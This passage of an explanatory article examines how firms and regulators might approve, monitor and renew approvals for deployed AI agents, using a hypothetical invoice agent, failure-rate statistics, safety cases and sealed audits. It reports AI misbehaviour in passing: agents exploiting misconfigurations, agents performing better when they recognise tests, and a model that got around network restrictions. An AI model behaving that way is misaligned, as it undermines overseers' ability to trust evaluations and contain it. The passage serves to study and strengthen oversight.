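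The practice that most clearly affects approvals is to design controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An assessor who follows it can't excuse an open folder by saying that the agent has no reason to look there. The firm with the invoice agent would have to plan for an administrator accidentally giving the agent too much access, and make sure that a second control or a monitor catches the result.

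According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies' guidance also says that organisations should start or resume training, evaluations or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Under this guidance, run-time checks therefore supplement authorisation rather than replace it.

Mitiga's executive, whose company sells security services, objects that the document neglects the outsiders whom agents harm. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The document tells operators to notify affected third parties and share timelines with their responders, as National Law Review notes. But it offers little to an organisation that discovers someone else's agent in its systems. The duty to revoke credentials covers only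 those the operator controls, so victims have to find and cancel the rest themselves.

The second objection in TechRadar is that the list of things to monitor leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, access grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. An agent that uses a valid token on another company's service may leave its clearest traces in that company's logs. BeyondTrust's article, however, says the same document's strongest advice is about identity, even though the document rarely uses the word. Both articles come from companies with products to sell, and both are partly right. The practices call for minimal access and for revoking credentials after an incident, but their four monitoring layers do not include identity. BeyondTrust adds that investigators will often struggle to judge whether an action was "uninstructed", because at the time of an incident they have an account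 and a list of actions but seldom know why the agent acted.

NIST is planning broader guidance. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop and listed an update of SP 800-61, the agency's general incident-response guide, among the next steps. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second could cover an agent that enters wrong invoices with no attacker involved and without breaking any controls.

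## Approvals that expire and are renewed on evidence

Even with tight limits and good monitors, the invoice agent will make some wrong entries, and the finance director has to decide how many the firm can tolerate. The third proposed replacement for deployment-time characterisation keeps the approval but makes it a claim about the agent's failure rate. The claim has a stated confidence, applies to one exact configuration and expires at a set point unless someone renews it with new evidence. NIST's framework already allows approvals with end dates, as well as ongoing authorisation without one. The proposal adds that the firm decides beforehand which results will end the approval.

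### The delegation contract

deVadoss works out this idea in detail in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026. He starts from a "delegation contract", which combines a frozen configuration, a claim about its failure rate on a declared mix of tasks, and a rule that withdraws the claim when its assumptions no longer hold. (*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses the same term for a statement of an agent's task and authority. It measures how easily people can review the agent's work, not how often the agent fails.)

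In symbols, the claim is

$$\kappa = (a, \hat{q}, \tau, \alpha, \beta, H, \pi_f, \Pi)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Configuration: model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits | The versions in the annex, plus the supplier notes |
| $\hat{q}$ | Declared mix of tasks | 90% matching invoices, 8% small price differences, 2% other |
| $\tau$ | Failure threshold | 1 wrong entry in 1,000 |
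| $\alpha$ | Certification level: the accepted chance of approving an agent whose true failure rate is $\tau$ or worse | 5% |
| $\beta$ | Monitoring level: the accepted chance of a false alarm while the claim is still true | 5% |
| $H$ | Horizon, counted in tasks | 9,000 |
| $\pi_f$ | Fallback | The clerk enters invoices by hand |
| $\Pi$ | The ways of operating that the claim permits | Enter an invoice or refer it to the clerk |

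A digest, a short code calculated from the agent's files, identifies the configuration. Changing one character of the instructions produces a different digest, so a guard program can compare the running agent with the approved one.

To certify the agent, an auditor runs it on tasks drawn from the declared mix, counts the failures and works out the highest failure rate compatible with that count, as the firm did for its 300 clean tests. The agent passes if that rate is no higher than $\tau$. If the sample is large enough, the agent can pass with some failures. In deVadoss's main example, with a threshold of 5%, an $\alpha$ of 2.5% and 400 tasks, an agent can fail 11 times and still pass.

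The approval ends if the monitor raises an alarm, the digest no longer matches or the agent reaches its horizon. The fallback then takes over until the agent passes a new audit.

Because deVadoss counts memory as part of the configuration, the invoice agent's digest would change whenever it saved a note about a supplier, and the agent would lose its approval. The firm could freeze the notes between renewals, but that would stop the agent from learning. It could instead leave the notes out of the digest and fix only the rules for what they may contain, but that would allow the kind of change that, in March, stopped the agent from asking about small price differences.

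The digest also misses changes that happen outside the files. It would have detected the new model in February, but not the clerk's expense claims in May. deVadoss acknowledges that the guard detects only departures from what the deployer declared. He also suggests treating any change to the configuration as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, a far stricter standard than the Act's definition.

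deVadoss has tried the scheme only in simulations, with no language model or working system. His numbers show what the rules would do under conditions he chose, and he proposes a trial with a real software agent as the next step.

### One renewal for the invoice agent

Suppose the firm buys a competitor, and the agent now handles 100 invoices a day, weekends included. The January tests supported a failure rate just under 1%, which could now mean a wrong entry almost every day. The finance director wants evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If no task fails, the number of tasks required is

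$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 2{,}995$$

At 100 tasks a day, completing 2,995 without a wrong entry takes 30 days, during which the agent works under its old, looser approval. A single wrong entry raises the requirement to about 4,740 tasks, or 48 days. Even a good agent has only a 22% chance of avoiding one over 2,995 tasks if its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000.

Suppose the AI company releases an update on day 20 and the firm installs it. The 2,000 clean tasks so far are evidence that the old version's failure rate is below 0.15%. Under deVadoss's rule, they don't count towards the new version, so the firm starts again and cannot finish before day 50. If another update arrives on day 40, the firm won't finish on day 50 either.

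The table gives the lowest failure rate that a perfect record can support, at 95% confidence, just before each update resets the count.

| Tasks a week | Update every 2 weeks | Update every 4 weeks | Update every 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75% | 0.37% | 0.12% |
| 700 | 0.21% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 0.007% | 0.002% |

A firm that processes 200 invoices a week cannot support a rate of 1 in 1,000 even if it updates its agent only once a quarter, while a company with 10,000 tasks a week can do so in just over two days. The small firm has to accept a looser claim, delay updates (including ones that fix security flaws) or find evidence elsewhere.

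If no update intervenes and the agent passes, the approval runs for 9,000 tasks, or 90 days. An agent that fails exactly once in 1,000 tasks would average nine wrong entries in that time. If the firm withdraws the approval at the fifteenth wrong entry, such an agent has about a 4% chance of losing it, which is within the 5% monitoring level. The allowance of 14 is what engineers call an error budget, a number of failures that people accept in advance and that triggers action when exceeded.

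Renewal requires stronger evidence than the absence of an alarm. If the clerk has checked all 9,000 entries, finding three wrong still supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000, but finding four does not. With four to 14 wrong entries, the firm has no grounds to stop the agent early but too little evidence to renew the approval, so it lapses.

A count like this reacts slowly. If the failure rate jumped to 1%, the fifteenth wrong entry would take about 15 days to appear. deVadoss uses a statistical monitor that evaluates the evidence as it arrives. In his simulations, it detected a jump from 2% to 20% after 55 tasks on average, but it missed a jump from 2% to 8% in more than half of the runs.

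Only tasks that somebody has checked count as evidence. Checking 9,000 entries at two minutes each takes 300 hours, which could use up much of the time the firm hoped to save. The firm could check a random third instead, but then a single wrong entry in the sample would prevent renewal.

### Carrying evidence over an update

The firm can shorten the wait by running the 2,000 stored invoices through the new version overnight on day 20. If every entry is correct, and the replayed invoices count as much as new ones, the firm needs only 995 more tasks and finishes on day 30 after all.

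Replay works well for the invoice agent because each message largely stands alone and the clerk has already confirmed the right entry. It works much less well for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because the stored replies answer messages that the new version might never have sent. Replaying old invoices also can't show how the invoice agent will handle a new kind of forgery.

Running the two versions side by side saves checking. Whenever the new version makes a wrong entry, either the old version made the same one or the two disagreed. So if $d$ is the share of tasks on which they disagree,

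$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

The clerk then has to read only the disagreements. But to bring the sum below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the firm could need about 7,400 clean tasks from the old version and another 7,400 on which the versions agree. A firm with a long record and an expensive checker might find that worthwhile.

Another option is to give old evidence partial credit. If each task by the old version counts as half a task, the firm finishes on day 40. But nothing in the record justifies choosing one half, and a newer model can be worse in a way that matters, as GPT-6 Astra was in the AI Security Institute's simulation.

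Frequent renewals also create more chances to approve a bad agent. If an agent is exactly at the failure threshold and each audit has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten audits is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. By an error budget, deVadoss means a limit on this risk of wrong approvals, not on wrong entries.

One way to stay within it is to halve $\alpha$ at each renewal. For the invoice agent, the first renewal would then take about 3,700 clean tasks and the tenth about 9,900. Over 24 simulated renewals, this method approved acceptable agents only 21% of the time. Keeping $\alpha$ constant approved them 94% of the time, but produced at least one wrong approval in 23% of sequences when the bad agents were right at the threshold.

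Under a third method, the company starts with an allowance of permitted risk. Each audit uses some of it, and passing restores some. This method approved 92% of acceptable agents. It limits the share of approvals that are wrong, but at least one wrong approval in a long sequence is still quite likely (34% in the simulation). deVadoss leaves the choice to policymakers. He adds that a regulator should set one allowance for a whole company, because the company could otherwise split a deployment into several and start each with a full allowance.

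### Widening an agent's autonomy in stages

The firm can grant partial approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "progressive deployment", in which an agent starts with little access and independence. The operator keeps evaluating the agent, widens its scope as understanding grows and narrows it after failures.

The invoice agent might begin by proposing entries for the clerk to confirm. After 3,000 clean proposals it could enter invoices up to €1,000 by itself, and later up to €10,000. The firm would learn about the agent's weaknesses while mistakes cost little. But evidence from one stage only partly applies to the next. A forger has little reason to fake a €900 invoice, so raising the limit could attract attacks that the agent has never faced. The clerk also sees every mistake while confirming each entry, but would miss some once the agent works alone.

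*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes adjusting autonomy action by action. The agent may take an action $a$ by itself only if

$$\Pr(a \text{ meets every condition}) \ge \theta(R(a))$$

where $R(a)$ is the severity of the action and $\theta$ is a required probability that never falls as severity rises. The conditions cover the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's authority. The firm might require 90% for looking up an order and 99.9% for entering €9,000, and have the agent ask the clerk whenever it falls short. The probability may itself come from a model's judgement, however, and a model that reports 99.9% could be wrong far more often than once in 1,000. The firm would have to test that too.

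OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged internal release in which staff had limited, monitored use of a model that could work for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

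This is good evidence that a limited release can expose failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI tested them on failures it already knew about, and the replays did not always reproduce the original misconduct.

### Safety cases

A failure rate is only part of what an official needs to know. A safety case combines that rate with other evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that such cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI use them.

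The wholesale firm's case might argue that the agent's mistakes will not cost more than the firm can absorb, with three supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot release payments | A technician's inspection | After any change to tools or access |
| It gets fewer than 1 entry in 1,000 wrong | 2,995 checked tasks without a failure | After a new model or instructions, 15 wrong entries or 9,000 tasks |
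| The clerk notices most wrong entries before payment | A drill with 50 planted mistakes | When the clerk changes or has much more work |

To keep the safety case current, the firm has to link each claim to the events that could make it false. When the model changes on day 20, the firm has to rebuild the evidence on wrong entries, but the agent still can't release payments and the clerk is as alert as before. The finance director could keep the agent running and have the clerk confirm every entry until the count is complete. Under deVadoss's digest, the same change would cancel the whole approval. A safety case is more flexible, but it depends on somebody judging correctly which claims a change affects, and it doesn't protect against harms that no claim covers.

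OpenAI has applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for the results of its actions, so the system under review changes during the run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

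The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company. The finance director therefore could not use them to decide whether to approve an agent. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also said that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

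### Where a good record misleads

The biggest gap in an approval based on failure rates is its handling of rare, severe harms. deVadoss gives every failure the same weight and leaves severity for later work. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has an ordinary wrong entry that costs the firm €20, and one in 10,000 leads to a €50,000 loss. Ordinary mistakes then cost an average of 2 cents per invoice, while the rare ones cost €5. Yet the agent has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a large loss. To show that such losses happen less than once in a million tasks, the firm would need about 82 years of work without one, at 100 invoices a day. It would do better to prevent them by limiting what the agent can do, and use the failure rate for mistakes it can afford.

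A good average can also hide poor work on unusual tasks. In one of deVadoss's examples, an agent fails 2% of the time on most tasks but 15% of the time on a group that makes up 1% of the total. An audit of 400 tasks against a 5% threshold approves the agent 85% of the time. To certify the small group separately, an auditor would need about 312 tasks from it, which would take a random sample of about 31,200. At 100 tasks a day, the firm would need ten months to collect them. If the expense claims are such a group, thousands of clean supplier invoices are almost no evidence of how well the agent handles the claims.

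Whoever declares the mix of tasks may also have a reason to make it look easy. In simulations where the deployer faced no penalty, it declared the true mix in only 2.4% of cases, and agents that should have failed passed 46% of the time. A large enough penalty for declaring a mix that differed from the real traffic cut that pass rate to 0.2%. Someone outside the firm would have to see the traffic to set the penalty.

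An agent that behaves better during assessment can also be approved when it shouldn't be. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit, in which an auditor randomly selects real tasks before they arrive, locks the selection away and reveals it after the work is done, so the agent cannot tell which tasks will count. In his example, an agent fails 6% of the time, above the 5% limit. If it recognises every test and fails 60% less often on them, it passes 74% of ordinary audits but 0.2% of sealed ones.

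A sealed audit needs independent graders and covers only the period it samples. An agent that behaves well with little autonomy but badly with more would pass until its autonomy increased, which is a problem for anyone who expands autonomy because of a clean record. OpenAI's training guidelines take another approach and, according to The Indian Express, call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

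### Who can withdraw an approval

A system under ongoing authorisation keeps running until an official acts to stop it, whereas one with an expiring approval can keep running only if somebody renews the approval. deVadoss compares an expiring approval to a standard airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

The firm will still be under pressure to renew. At three minutes each, 100 invoices a day would take the clerk five hours to enter by hand. If the clerk now spends those hours on other work, the firm has no fallback. Stopping the agent can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a wrong entry costs €200 on average, entering an invoice by hand costs €3, and the clerk gets 1 in 500 wrong, an error rate that would not meet the threshold the firm set for the agent. If the agent's failure rate rises to 1%, handing over to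 the clerk saves €1.60 in mistakes per invoice but costs €3. Withdrawing the agent saves money only if its failure rate is above 1.7%. deVadoss warns that regulators who count only failures will always prefer withdrawal, because they leave out the cost of the fallback.

OpenAI's arrangements give some idea of the staff and authority required. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a central control can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11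 days after a model got around network restrictions on 20 September.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's September guidelines also say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. A veto is stronger than a right to object, but all the managers who hold one work for the company that wants the model.

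Outsiders have less power. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove material because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi argues that the arrangement gives less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

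The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. But it is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

deVadoss would give the power to withdraw approval to businesses that an agent's owner depends on, such as cloud platforms, app stores, payment services and insurers. They could demand a current record as a condition of service, and some of them could see the agent's real traffic. An insurer could refuse to cover the wholesale firm's losses once the invoice agent passed its 9,000th task without a renewal. deVadoss does not settle who would supervise these businesses, and calls this the main institutional problem that his scheme leaves open.
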